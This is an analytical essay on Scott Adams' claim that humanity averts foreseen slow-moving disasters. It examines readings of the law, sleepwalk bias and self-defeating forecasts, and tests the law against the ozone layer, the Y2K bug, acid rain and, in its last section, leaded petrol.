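# Adams' law of slow-moving disasters: does humanity avert the catastrophes it sees coming?

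## What Adams claimed and what would count as evidence

Adams' law of slow-moving disasters is the claim that humanity finds a way to avoid any slow-moving disaster it can see coming. It was proposed by Scott Adams, the American cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, a comic strip about office life. He died in January 2026, aged 68 (Jon Minton, *The Dilbert Future in Retrospect*, 2026). A slow-moving disaster here means a harm that builds over years or decades and that people publicly predict before most of the damage occurs.

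Adams meant the law as reassurance. If he was right, a loud and early warning of catastrophe is a reason to expect that the catastrophe will not come. He based this large conclusion on a handful of examples.

Adams first set out the law on his blog, probably in 2013, judging by his remarks on a falling gold price. The passage survives in a comment under Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), an essay on the forum LessWrong. "Whenever humanity can see a slow-moving disaster coming", Adams wrote, "we find a way to avoid it". He gave four examples. Thomas Malthus predicted that a growing population would run out of food, but farming improved. People in Adams' childhood expected a global nuclear war, which had not happened. Forecasters expected the oil to run out, but drillers found new ways to extract it. Others expected debt to destroy the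 American economy, but the deficit was shrinking and the stock market was rising.

The second wording comes from a fifteen-minute telephone interview with Adams. The interviewer wrote it up for LessWrong, no later than January 2014, in a *Review of Scott Adams’ “How to Fail at Almost Everything and Still Win Big”*, which gives the law as "any disaster we see coming with plenty of advance notice gets fixed." Adams was talking about the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and progress escapes human control. He thought it was very probable and would likely turn out all right because of his law. The reviewer added that, if so, the world would owe much to the people who had given the early warnings.

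Adams returned to the law in a December 2016 post on climate science. *Scott Adams on Climate Change* (2016), a thread on an American sports forum, reproduces the post. In it, Adams added the Year 2000 computer bug to his examples and claimed "an unbroken track record of avoiding doom". He ranked climate change near the bottom of his worries because he thought people would find ways to scrub the atmosphere if the danger was real. In another blog passage, which the American advocacy group FreedomWorks quoted in *The Future?*, he attributed every earlier escape to "human resourcefulness" and wrote that no climate model can predict it.

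The differences between these wordings matter when scoring a case. To "find a way to avoid" a disaster, people must act and the disaster must not happen, whereas a disaster that "gets fixed" may do considerable damage first. "Plenty of advance notice" sets a condition on the warning, and "slow-moving" sets one on the harm.

### Three readings

Taken literally, the law's "whenever", "any" and "unbroken" allow no exceptions. No number of averted disasters could prove it, because a single real, slow and visible danger that people failed to stop would refute it.

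A weaker reading is that people avert most of the slow-moving disasters they see coming. Testing this requires a list of foreseen disasters compiled without regard to how each one ended. Adams' examples can't provide that test, because he chose them to illustrate the law. One commenter on Schubert's essay asked for a representative sample of predictions and warnings, but admitted that it would be hard to gather.

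The law can also mean that people avert disasters more often than forecasters expect. Testing this claim requires a set of forecasts, each paired with its outcome. Evidence that people usually avert disasters is not evidence that forecasters are too pessimistic, or vice versa. If forecasters give each of 100 threats a 90% chance of ending in disaster and 70 do, they were too pessimistic, even though people failed to avert most of the disasters. If they give each threat a 10% chance and 20 end in disaster, they were too optimistic, even though people averted 80% of the disasters.

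How the law can be used depends on how it is read. Read literally, it implies that a visible, slow danger deserves no worry. If it means only that people avert most such dangers, it gives a starting estimate, which the details of a case can change a lot. If it means that forecasters are too gloomy, their estimates should be lowered, perhaps from a 60% risk to 40%, which is still alarming.

### Conditions and outcomes

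A case counts only if the danger is real and slow and people see it coming. Somebody must then fix it in time for the law to hold. Adams defined none of these terms, and one reader of the interview remarked on the "wiggle room".

The first question is whether the danger was real, since people can't avert a disaster that was never coming. Another commenter asked how many of the four examples had been real impending disasters and how many were scares that the media enjoyed. Peter Huber, in *The Bug That Didn't Bark* (2000), had already proposed what he called the anchorman law: if the television newsreader Peter Jennings can see a technological catastrophe coming, "then it isn't". Huber and Adams both observed that predicted dooms tend not to arrive, but Huber thought the warnings were wrong, while Adams, at least in his first wording, thought people acted to prevent the disasters.

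Adams gave no argument for counting slowness in humanity's favour, but he evidently thought it gave people time to prepare. According to a report on slow threats from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, slow problems "seldom galvanize people to action" even when they get attention, because human brains did not evolve to respond to large threats that move slowly. Both could be right, since a slow threat gives people more time to act but feels less urgent.

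Adams' "we" does not specify who has to see the disaster coming, and the people who see the harm, suffer it and profit from it may be different people. A commenter recalled that several American agencies had held pieces of the warning before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but no one had put them together. The Atlantic slave trade is a harder case. One side in the comments dated the alarm from the Quakers' campaign of the 1780s, which helped to end the British trade within about twenty years, and called that prompt. The other side replied that the slavers had known what they were doing since the sixteenth century.

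A defender of Adams answered the September 2001 example by saying that he used a narrower sense of "known". That may be fair to Adams, but it shows how the law could become true by definition. If a disaster happens and its happening proves that nobody had really seen it coming, no case can ever count against him. A fair test has to settle whether the danger was real, slow and visible from what people knew beforehand, and only then look at the ending. The possible endings are these:

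| Outcome | What happened | Bearing on the law |
|---|---|---|
| Averted threat | The danger was real, people acted, and the great harm did not come | Supports it |
| Reduced harm | People acted, and serious harm came anyway, though less than if they had done nothing | Refutes the literal reading; counts in part for the weaker ones |
| Suffered harm, after an ignored warning | The warning was correct, and no adequate action came in time | Counts against it |
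| False alarm | The danger was absent or minor | None, though it can pass for a success |
| Still undecided | The harm is still building, or the predicted date lies ahead | None yet |

The table leaves out luck. If a real danger passes for reasons unrelated to anyone's efforts, the world is better off, but the outcome isn't evidence that humanity can avert disasters. Any argument based on humanity's survival of the nuclear age has to account for the possibility that it was luck.

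### Smoking as a test case

Under the review of Adams' book, a commenter listed seven disasters that people had not fixed in time: the Mongols, Hitler, deforestation before the industrial age, tobacco, overfishing, antibiotic resistance (still undecided) and the African slave trade. A second commenter, here called the defender, objected that the list mostly complained that these things had happened at all. Was smoking "fixed" once every smoker knew the risks, or only once nobody smoked? A third commenter, here called the critic, offered tobacco as a counterexample and debated it with the defender.

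The defender argued that smoking was two crises, one of which had been dealt with. In the United States, regulation and education had cut deaths within a few decades, and Americans who bought cigarettes generally knew the risks. Deaths were still rising mainly in developing countries, where cigarettes were fairly new, and those with working governments would probably follow the American example.

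The critic wanted to count deaths everywhere, and saw no reason for a dispassionate observer to weigh deaths in poorer countries differently. The critic also argued that splitting the problem in two did not help, because if the best anyone could say of the second crisis was that it would start improving "pretty soon", it was getting worse. The critic has the stronger argument, because Adams made his claim about humanity, and success in one country isn't enough to support it.

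The critic proposed 2000 as the deadline for smoking death rates to peak. By then they had begun to fall in rich countries, and only weak tobacco control had prevented the same elsewhere. The date is a judgement, but a lenient one, since by the critic's reckoning smoking had been known to be deadly since the 1950s. Some deadline is necessary because without one, every failure could be called "still undecided" forever.

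The critic didn't think a problem that is still growing could count as fixed, and made "not getting worse" the minimum. That is a sensible minimum, but whether a problem meets it depends on what one measures. The number of deaths can rise while each person's risk falls, simply because there are more people. Smoking also kills decades after the first cigarette, so deaths keep rising for years after people start to quit. Anyone who tracks only yearly deaths will therefore notice the improvement late. The number of new smokers is also misleading on its own, because it can suggest the problem is solved while millions of people are still going to die from smoking.

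Smoking still kills between seven and eight million people a year worldwide, including deaths from second-hand smoke, according to recent World Health Organization estimates. Even the supposed American success looks modest in the critic's rough arithmetic, which started from a campaign group's estimate of 400,000 smokers' deaths a year. Thirteen years of life lost per smoker, at a guessed value of $50,000 a year, gives an annual loss of $260 billion, compared with $71 billion in government spending caused by smoking.

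So the United States counts as a case of reduced harm, and the world falls somewhere between reduced and suffered. Smoking isn't an averted threat under any of the disputed choices of country or deadline, and this case alone is enough to refute the literal reading of the law. It counts against the claim that people avert most disasters but doesn't refute it. To tell from smoking whether forecasters are too gloomy, someone would first have to find out what experts in the 1950s expected smokers and governments to do.

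### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert's essay defends a version of the claim that is about forecasters. He thinks people underestimate how much others will do to avoid a bad outcome. They assume that society will sleepwalk into disaster, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and scarce resources, and the Year 2000 bug.

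He suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend takes less mental effort than working out how people will change it. The other is that speakers and their audiences confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction, in Schubert's sense, is what the speaker would bet on, while a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts.

The climate scientist Victor Venema, replying to Adams' December post in *Scott Adams* (2016), wrote that how societies will respond is an even harder question than what warming will do, and that it lies outside natural science. A projection that leaves out the response is a warning. If governments then cut emissions and the worst never comes, the projection was not too pessimistic, because it did not predict what governments would do. This somewhat weakens Schubert's evidence. To the extent that the famous failed predictions were warnings, the people who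 read them as forecasts made the error, and the forecasters may not have been biased.

Schubert suggests a reason why people who want action might predict disaster outright. A warning about what happens "if no action is taken" moves few people, because everyone knows that somebody will do something. A prediction that disaster is likely, all things considered, is more frightening and so more effective.

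When a commenter pointed out the resemblance to Adams' law, Schubert replied that Adams had made a claim about what happens, all things considered, while he was offering sleepwalk bias as a *pro tanto* consideration, one that others may outweigh. He did not deny that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and he allowed that stronger considerations might leave people too optimistic on balance about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future.

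One comment under the essay listed four counterexamples: the First World War, which broke out after more than a month of crisis; Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union; the *Titanic* and its half-empty lifeboats; and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert asked whether these were only disasters that people had failed to prevent, or also cases where observers had wrongly expected somebody to act. This was the right question, because a disaster counts against sleepwalk bias only if people had forecast that someone would prevent it.

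The comments did lead him to add, in April 2016, a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or be uncertain to happen. Voters may see it coming but care more about this year's concerns. Conflict, or the temptation to let others pay, may block a joint response. The problem may also be technically harder than people thought. Adams' terms "slow-moving" and "see coming" cover speed and observation, but his law doesn't address conflict, free riding or technical difficulty. A danger could therefore meet all his conditions while all three of these obstacles still hindered the response.

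Schubert did not test his claims about sleepwalk bias. He gave a short list of examples, chosen because they fit, and guessed that people expect about the same amount of sleepwalking for every danger when the real amount varies a great deal. If he is right, a general correction towards optimism would be a poor tool, because it would make forecasts worse in the cases where people really do sleepwalk.

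### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A self-defeating prediction is a forecast of harm that makes the harm less likely by prompting action. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay in the newsletter Unfolding Atlas, compares forecasting these risks to aiming at a target that moves with every shot. A high estimate alarms policymakers into acting, which lowers the true risk, while a low estimate reassures them and the true risk rises.

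Let *p* be the probability of disaster that the forecaster announces and *f(p)* the real probability once people have reacted. Suppose, for illustration, that *f(p)* = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the forecaster announces 80%, the reaction lowers the real risk to 32%. If the forecaster announces 10%, complacency leaves it at 74%. An announcement of 50% is accurate, because the real risk is then also 50%. A reader of the essay pointed out that such a fixed point must exist whenever the real risk changes smoothly with the announced one, and that the same holds for many forecasts made at once. There may be no fixed point if the response comes in a jump. For example, if a government does nothing when the announced risk is below 40% and everything it can when it is above, so that the real risk is 80% in the first case and 10% in the second, no announced probability will match the real one.

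Sound forecasts of disaster are therefore usually possible, but the forecaster has to predict how the audience will respond as well as the danger itself. The essay's remedy is to give two conditional forecasts, one of the chance of disaster if nobody responds and one of the chance given some stated response. Decision-makers can also use the difference between the two to judge how much acting is worth. Anyone checking Adams' law needs the first forecast to judge whether there was a real danger to avert, and the second to compare with the outcome when asking whether forecasters are too gloomy.

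Most of the famous warnings came with neither figure, which leaves room for the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention makes a warning look mistaken because no disaster follows. Huber published his anchorman law on 4 January 2000, three days after the world's computers had entered the new year without catastrophe, and concluded that the Year 2000 prediction had been "altogether wrong". Adams counted the same outcome as a disaster avoided. The absence of a catastrophe fits both accounts equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as the faults that engineers found before the date or what happened to organisations and countries that had done little to prepare.

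## Case histories of success: the ozone layer, the Year 2000 bug and acid rain

The ozone layer supports Adams' law better than any of his four original examples. Chemists warned of the danger before anyone had measured a serious loss, governments acted on the warning, and scientists have tracked the results since. The Year 2000 bug, which Adams did use, is harder to judge because people still disagree about how much harm it would have done if left unfixed. Acid rain was a real danger and the remedy worked, but the rain damaged lakes and forests first.

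### The ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule. A thin layer of it, 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees their chlorine. Then two reactions follow:

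Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also stay in the air for decades. If governments acted only once the damage was visible, it would keep growing for years afterwards.

The chemical industry replied that nobody had observed any such loss, and lobbied against regulation for a decade. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. But American shoppers turned away from aerosols in the mid-1970s, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other propellants were cheap, but their use in cooling, foams and solvents kept growing. Meanwhile, the threat seemed to shrink as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered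 its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No forecaster had expected this "ozone hole". Modellers had left out the reactions of chlorine compounds on the surfaces of cloud particles in the extremely cold polar air. The 1974 warning was right about the cause, but the later official estimates of ozone loss were much too low for Antarctica.

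The hole's contribution to the treaty is less clear than the usual story suggests. Governments had already signed a framework agreement, the Vienna Convention, in March 1985, two months before news of the hole broke. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately set the hole aside because nobody had yet proved its cause. Research flights that tied it to chlorine were still under way when they met in Montreal in September 1987. The hole alarmed the public, which probably made it easier for governments to agree, but the negotiators accepted costly limits before its cause was proven.

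The industry's position had changed too, and in 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits. Chemists knew of possible substitutes for CFCs, but these cost more, and no firm could sell them while CFCs stayed legal and cheap. A worldwide limit would create a market for them. It would also spare American companies the worst outcome for them, a ban at home that didn't apply to foreign competitors.

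The American government also had a strong reason to act whatever other countries did. Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the Environmental Protection Agency put the treaty's cost to the United States at $21 billion and its benefits, mainly avoided deaths from skin cancer, at about $3.6 trillion. If no other country had cut its CFCs, the United States would have paid the same and still gained about $1.4 trillion. Even if the benefits were overestimated tenfold, they would have exceeded the cost. Free riding, one of the obstacles on Schubert's list, was therefore a much smaller problem than usual for the country whose support mattered most.

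Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to stop trading in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. Poorer countries got ten extra years, and in 1990 the members created a Multilateral Fund to help pay for their conversion. In November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

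The cuts agreed in 1987 would have only halved CFC use, and chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. The parties tightened the terms in 1990 and again in 1992, when they moved the end of CFC production in rich countries up to 1996. If they had stopped at the 1987 cuts, the ozone layer would today be a case of reduced harm at best.

### How well the treaty worked

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Secretariat, but the gases already in the air take much longer to disappear. Over Antarctica, their level has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to where it was before the ozone hole, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a news release from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather and climate agency. Ozone itself has improved only slightly. Outside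 the polar regions, it was still 2% below its 1964–1980 average in 2017–2020 and had been rising by about 0.3% a decade, according to figures in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, and its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). But the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and atmosphere, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. In the same announcement, Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had stayed at their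 2000 level.

The chain of causes is better evidence that the treaty worked. Production of the gases fell after governments restricted it, their concentrations in the air then peaked and declined, and the ozone loss levelled off and began to reverse. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, 16 simulations that included these gases also closely matched the size and year-to-year variation of the ozone changes that satellites measured. As the title indicates, the harm had begun before Molina and Rowland wrote their paper, so they foresaw the disaster in the sense that most of it was still to come.

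In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues simulated the "world avoided", in which the output of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Loss on the scale of the Antarctic hole spread to the tropics in the 2050s. By 2060, skin-burning ultraviolet light had more than doubled during summer at northern middle latitudes.

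The study's weak point is its assumption of endless growth. People would have noticed the sunburn long before 2060 and presumably acted. The study therefore overstates how much more the 1987 treaty achieved than a later one, agreed in greater panic, would have. But its forecast of what would happen if nobody responded shows that there was a real disaster to avert.

In their 2022 assessment, WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. They may revise these dates in their next assessment, whose full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November 2026, NOAA still described recovery later this century as on track. The treaty came 13 years after the warning, and on the 2022 dates Antarctic ozone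 will recover 79 years after the treaty.

One loophole could add to that. The negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that more now leaks. The leakage is about 3.6%, and the use of these feedstocks grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to *Repair delayed* (2026), an account of the study in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. At current rates this would delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. That date seems to refer to the chemicals rather than to ozone, since a seven-year delay from 2040 would end in 2047. Rocket launches are a smaller worry. In the rocket study, ambitious growth in launches reduced ozone outside the polar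 regions by 0.29%.

The threat to the ozone layer was averted, although the hole still opens every southern spring and people have had some additional skin cancers. This case supports Adams' law under any of the three readings.

### The Year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. The method worked as long as every date fell in the same century. In 2000 a program that subtracted a birth year of 65 from a current year of 00 would get an age of −65. Other programs would sort new records before old ones, treat valid cards as expired or charge a century of interest. Some programmers had also forgotten that 2000, unlike 1900, was a leap year.

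Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, published a warning about the Year 2000 bug in 1971. Almost nobody acted on it, and for a long time that was reasonable, because memory was expensive and managers expected to replace their programs well before 2000. Many of the programs stayed in use, however. In 1993 the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager drew wide attention to the problem with "Doomsday 2000", an article in the trade newspaper *Computerworld*. Even then, executives were reluctant to pay for work that would only keep their systems running as before.

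Early failures helped to change their minds. In the 1990s shops found that their terminals rejected credit cards that expired in 2000, and a school in Minnesota invited a 104-year-old woman to join its kindergarten. Auditors, insurers and lawyers began asking companies about their preparations. The deadline was also fixed. By 1998 the US government had a council to coordinate the repairs.

The repairs were tedious but well understood. Programmers could lengthen every year to four digits, which meant changing the stored data as well as the programs. Or they could use a cheaper method called windowing, in which a program reads 00 to 29, say, as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, though this only postpones the problem. Then they had to test whether the repaired systems still worked with one another. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300–600 billion, and the US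 Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion.

The Year 2000 bug caused very little disruption on 1 January 2000. Some American spy satellites stopped delivering usable data for a few days, and monitoring equipment failed at Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone. One of the most serious known failures was discovered months later. A hospital computer in Sheffield had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and so given more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The fault was therefore real and could do serious harm, so Huber's view that the prediction had been altogether wrong goes too far.

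The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that most of the hundreds of billions spent on the Year 2000 bug was unproductive or at least misdirected. He would have repaired critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they broke. Critics of the spending point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, and came through about as well. In the United States, fewer than a third of school districts had finished their essential repairs four months before the deadline, and by a contemporary estimate 1.5 million small businesses had done nothing. Yet on the first working day of 2000, the government agency that supports small businesses took about 40 calls about computer trouble, which was roughly normal.

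Defenders of the spending reply that the laggards gained from other people's repairs. Microsoft, IBM and other big suppliers fixed their products for everyone, and by 1999 late starters could copy methods that others had paid to develop. Countries like Russia also relied less on computers and could fall back on manual controls. This is a good reply, because the comparison measures only what a country gained from its own extra work while everyone else was already making repairs. Suppose a bank has 100 dangerous faults, suppliers fix 80 of them, and a diligent bank finds and fixes another 15. The diligent bank is left with 5 faults and the lazy one with 20. Comparing the two shows the value of the last 15 repairs, but not what would have happened if all 100 faults had stayed in place everywhere.

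But the reply doesn't justify the forecasts, because those who expected serious trouble knew in 1999 that suppliers were issuing fixes and still expected the laggards to suffer. The US State Department, for example, let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova before the new year. Suppliers also could not repair programs that organisations had written for themselves, and the laggards had plenty of those. Many governments and companies began their 2000 financial year during 1999, which tested their systems early, and few reported serious failures.

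On 1 January 2010 a date fault in the chips of about 30 million German bank cards made them misread the year. Customers had trouble paying and withdrawing cash for several days until the banks reprogrammed their machines. This supports Quiggin's view that people can often fix such faults after they appear. It is weaker evidence about 2000, when the same engineers might have faced thousands of different faults in the same week, some of them in the systems they needed for the repairs.

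The Year 2000 repairs probably averted a good deal of disruption, but people overpaid for them. The collapse of civilisation that some feared was probably never a real risk, so the bug supports Adams' law less than he thought. It was an averted disaster if costly failures in banks, hospitals and payrolls count as one, but closer to a false alarm if only a breakdown of power and food supplies does. The preparedness paradox prevents a firmer answer, since nobody left a whole economy unrepaired for comparison.

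### Acid rain

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. These turn into sulphuric and nitric acid in the air and come down in rain, snow and fog, often in another country. In 1967 the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén argued in a Stockholm newspaper that pollution from Britain and central Europe was acidifying Scandinavian lakes and killing their fish. Sweden took the case to the UN's environment conference in Stockholm in 1972.

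The countries that produced the pollution had little reason to cut it. Britain would pay for its cuts while much of the benefit went to Norway and Sweden, whereas the United States stood to gain from its own cuts in CFCs. Britain's tall chimneys, built to clean up the air nearby, sent the sulphur further away. British and West German officials disputed how much of it crossed the sea, until monitoring organised by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, confirmed in 1977 that a lot did. The American government chose to do more research. Congress authorised a ten-year programme to study the damage, according to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

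West Germany switched from opposing emission cuts to supporting them in 1982, after German scientists and newspapers reported that the country's own forests were dying. Pollution had damaged trees, but the fear that whole forests would vanish turned out to be exaggerated. Even so, these reports did more to protect Scandinavian fish than the previous fifteen years of mostly correct warnings about the fish.

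European governments had already signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, 21 countries promised to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Britain and Poland refused to sign. A second protocol in 1994 replaced the uniform 30% cut with targets based on how much acid the soil and water in each area could absorb. European sulphur emissions have since fallen by more than 80% from their peak.

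The first protocol probably did not cause much of this. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova, in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), compared countries that ratified it with countries that did not, and accounted for the fact that the countries most willing to cut emissions were also the most willing to sign. The ratifiers cut their emissions substantially, but the protocol had no detectable effect. Many of them had promised cuts they were going to make anyway. The move from coal to gas and nuclear power helped, as did the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after 1989. The protocol's effect matters less for Adams' law than it does for diplomats, since people can also avert a disaster through national laws, but the cuts that came from economic collapse were luck.

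In 1990 the United States Congress permanently limited sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations to about 9 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level. The government issued allowances to power companies, mostly for free, each permitting one ton of emissions. At the end of the year, a company had to hand in an allowance for every ton of emissions measured by monitors in its chimneys, or pay a heavy fine. It could sell spare allowances or save them for later.

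Trading lowers the total cost because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. Suppose two plants must each cut one ton, which costs the first $100 and the second $400. Without trading, they spend $500 in total. With trading, the first can cut two tons for $200 and sell its spare allowance to the second for $250. Emissions still fall by two tons, but the cuts cost only $200, and each company is $150 better off.

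Emissions from power stations fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to 10 million in 2004, while coal plants generated more electricity. They have since fallen below a million, as cheap natural gas and later rules on other pollutants reduced the use of coal. In 1995, the first year of the programme, the plants it covered emitted almost 40% less than their allowances permitted, because companies were saving allowances for the stricter limits due in 2000.

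The programme cost far less than forecast. Before the law passed, the Environmental Protection Agency expected the full programme to cost about $6 billion a year, and industry groups expected more. Later estimates put it at $1–2 billion. Trading explains only part of the difference. Curtis Carlson and colleagues, in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (2000), attributed most of the fall in the cost of cutting sulphur to technical progress and cheaper low-sulphur coal. Railways had lowered their rates after Congress deregulated them in 1980, so power stations in the Midwest could afford cleaner coal from Wyoming. Some of them would have switched without the law. The forecasters had underestimated how cheaply people would adapt. Their error is close to Schubert's sleepwalk bias, but it concerned the cost of the response rather than its likelihood.

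The programme's largest benefit was that people lived longer because they breathed in fewer fine sulphate particles. Few people were thinking about this benefit in 1990, but it accounts for nearly all of the $59–116 billion a year in estimated benefits that Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins cite in *The SO₂ Allowance Trading System* (2013). The lives saved made the programme well worth its cost. The benefit to lakes and forests, which was the reason for the law, was much smaller and came more slowly.

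Governments reduced the harm from acid rain but did not prevent it entirely. By the time they acted, acid had wiped out fish in thousands of lakes and rivers in southern Norway and Sweden. Sweden has spread lime on its lakes since the 1970s to neutralise the acid. In the eastern United States, a government assessment in 1996 found no known harm to most forests, but it did find damage to spruce and fir at high elevations that might spread if the pollution continued. Hansen and Tickner cited this finding to reject the claim that acid rain had been a false alarm. Acid also washes calcium out of the soil, and weathering rock replaces it slowly, so some forests and streams have stayed depleted for decades after the rain became less acidic.

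### What the three cases have in common

| | Ozone layer | Year 2000 bug | Acid rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early credible warning | 1974 | 1971 | 1967 |
| Main response | Treaty of 1987, tightened in 1990 and 1992 | Repairs, mostly in the late 1990s | European protocols from 1985, American law of 1990 |
| Who gained from acting | The United States would have gained even alone | Each organisation protected itself, and often others | Much of the benefit went downwind |
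| Harm that came anyway | A yearly hole, some skin cancer | Scattered failures | Dead lakes, damaged forests, poorer soils |
| Outcome | Averted threat | Averted threat of uncertain size | Reduced harm |

A few identifiable things caused all three problems: a family of chemicals, a way of writing dates, and the sulphur and nitrogen in smoke. Engineers could replace or remove them without anyone giving up refrigerators, computers or electricity. The cost fell mainly on companies and governments that could afford it. Inspectors could check that the work had been done by measuring gases in the air, testing programs or putting monitors in chimneys. Such dangers are unusually easy to fix, and people remember these cases partly because the fixes worked.

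Early notice mattered less than Adams supposed. The world had almost three decades' notice of the Year 2000 bug and did most of the work in the last few years. The Scandinavians waited 18 years for the first sulphur targets. Action usually came shortly after a change in someone's interests. DuPont could sell substitutes, executives faced lawsuits and a fixed date, and Germans feared for their own forests.

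The cases differ most in the effects of delay. Starting Year 2000 repairs in 1998 instead of 1990 made the work more expensive and more rushed, but date faults did most of their harm only once the date arrived. CFCs and acid rain were doing damage all along, and some of it will last for decades after the emissions stop, so even a successful response can come too late to save some of what it was meant to protect.

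## Case histories of failure and delay: leaded petrol, cod, Covid-19 and climate change

Experts warned about leaded petrol, overfishing off Newfoundland, pandemics and climate change before most of the harm happened, and in each case people did too little or acted too late. Like the successes, these cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often warnings fail, but they help identify what goes wrong in a response. The people who could stop the harm may not see it (visibility), or they may lose by stopping it (incentive). The remedy may be expensive even for those who want it (cost), or it may work only if others join in (coordination).

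### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from igniting too early in the cylinder, which let carmakers build more powerful engines. Alcohol had the same effect, but nobody could patent it. According to The Conversation, Midgley falsely told a newspaper that lead was the only way to prevent early ignition.

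Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery that made the lead additive for petrol went to hospital, and five died after convulsions, as Arab News' *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* recounts. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gas, estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall on New York's Fifth Avenue alone. He also predicted what was in effect a slow-moving disaster, in which the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly all cars would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. His prediction proved correct.

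The industry kept control of the evidence. General Motors paid for a US Bureau of Mines study on condition that the company could approve the findings, according to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*. The bureau found the additive safe. At a government conference in Washington in May 1925, a vice-president of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it a "gift of God". Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, opposed it. She said afterwards, in a statement reprinted by Cosmos, that no lead industry had ever become completely safe, even under the strictest control.

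Ethyl suspended sales while a government committee investigated. The committee had seven months, far too short to detect a slow poison, and found no grounds for a ban. It asked the government to keep studying the question, but the government left this to the industry. For the next forty years nearly all the research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser. Kehoe argued that everybody naturally carries some lead and that it does no harm below a certain level. Anyone who wanted a ban would have to prove that petrol was already making the public ill. That was almost impossible, because by then hardly anybody was left unexposed for comparison.

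Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had used lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, and had to build an extremely clean laboratory because lead from the air kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally, so the level Kehoe called normal was common but not natural. Patterson and two colleagues then measured lead in Greenland ice, where each year's snow preserves a record of the air. They found that lead had risen several hundredfold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940.

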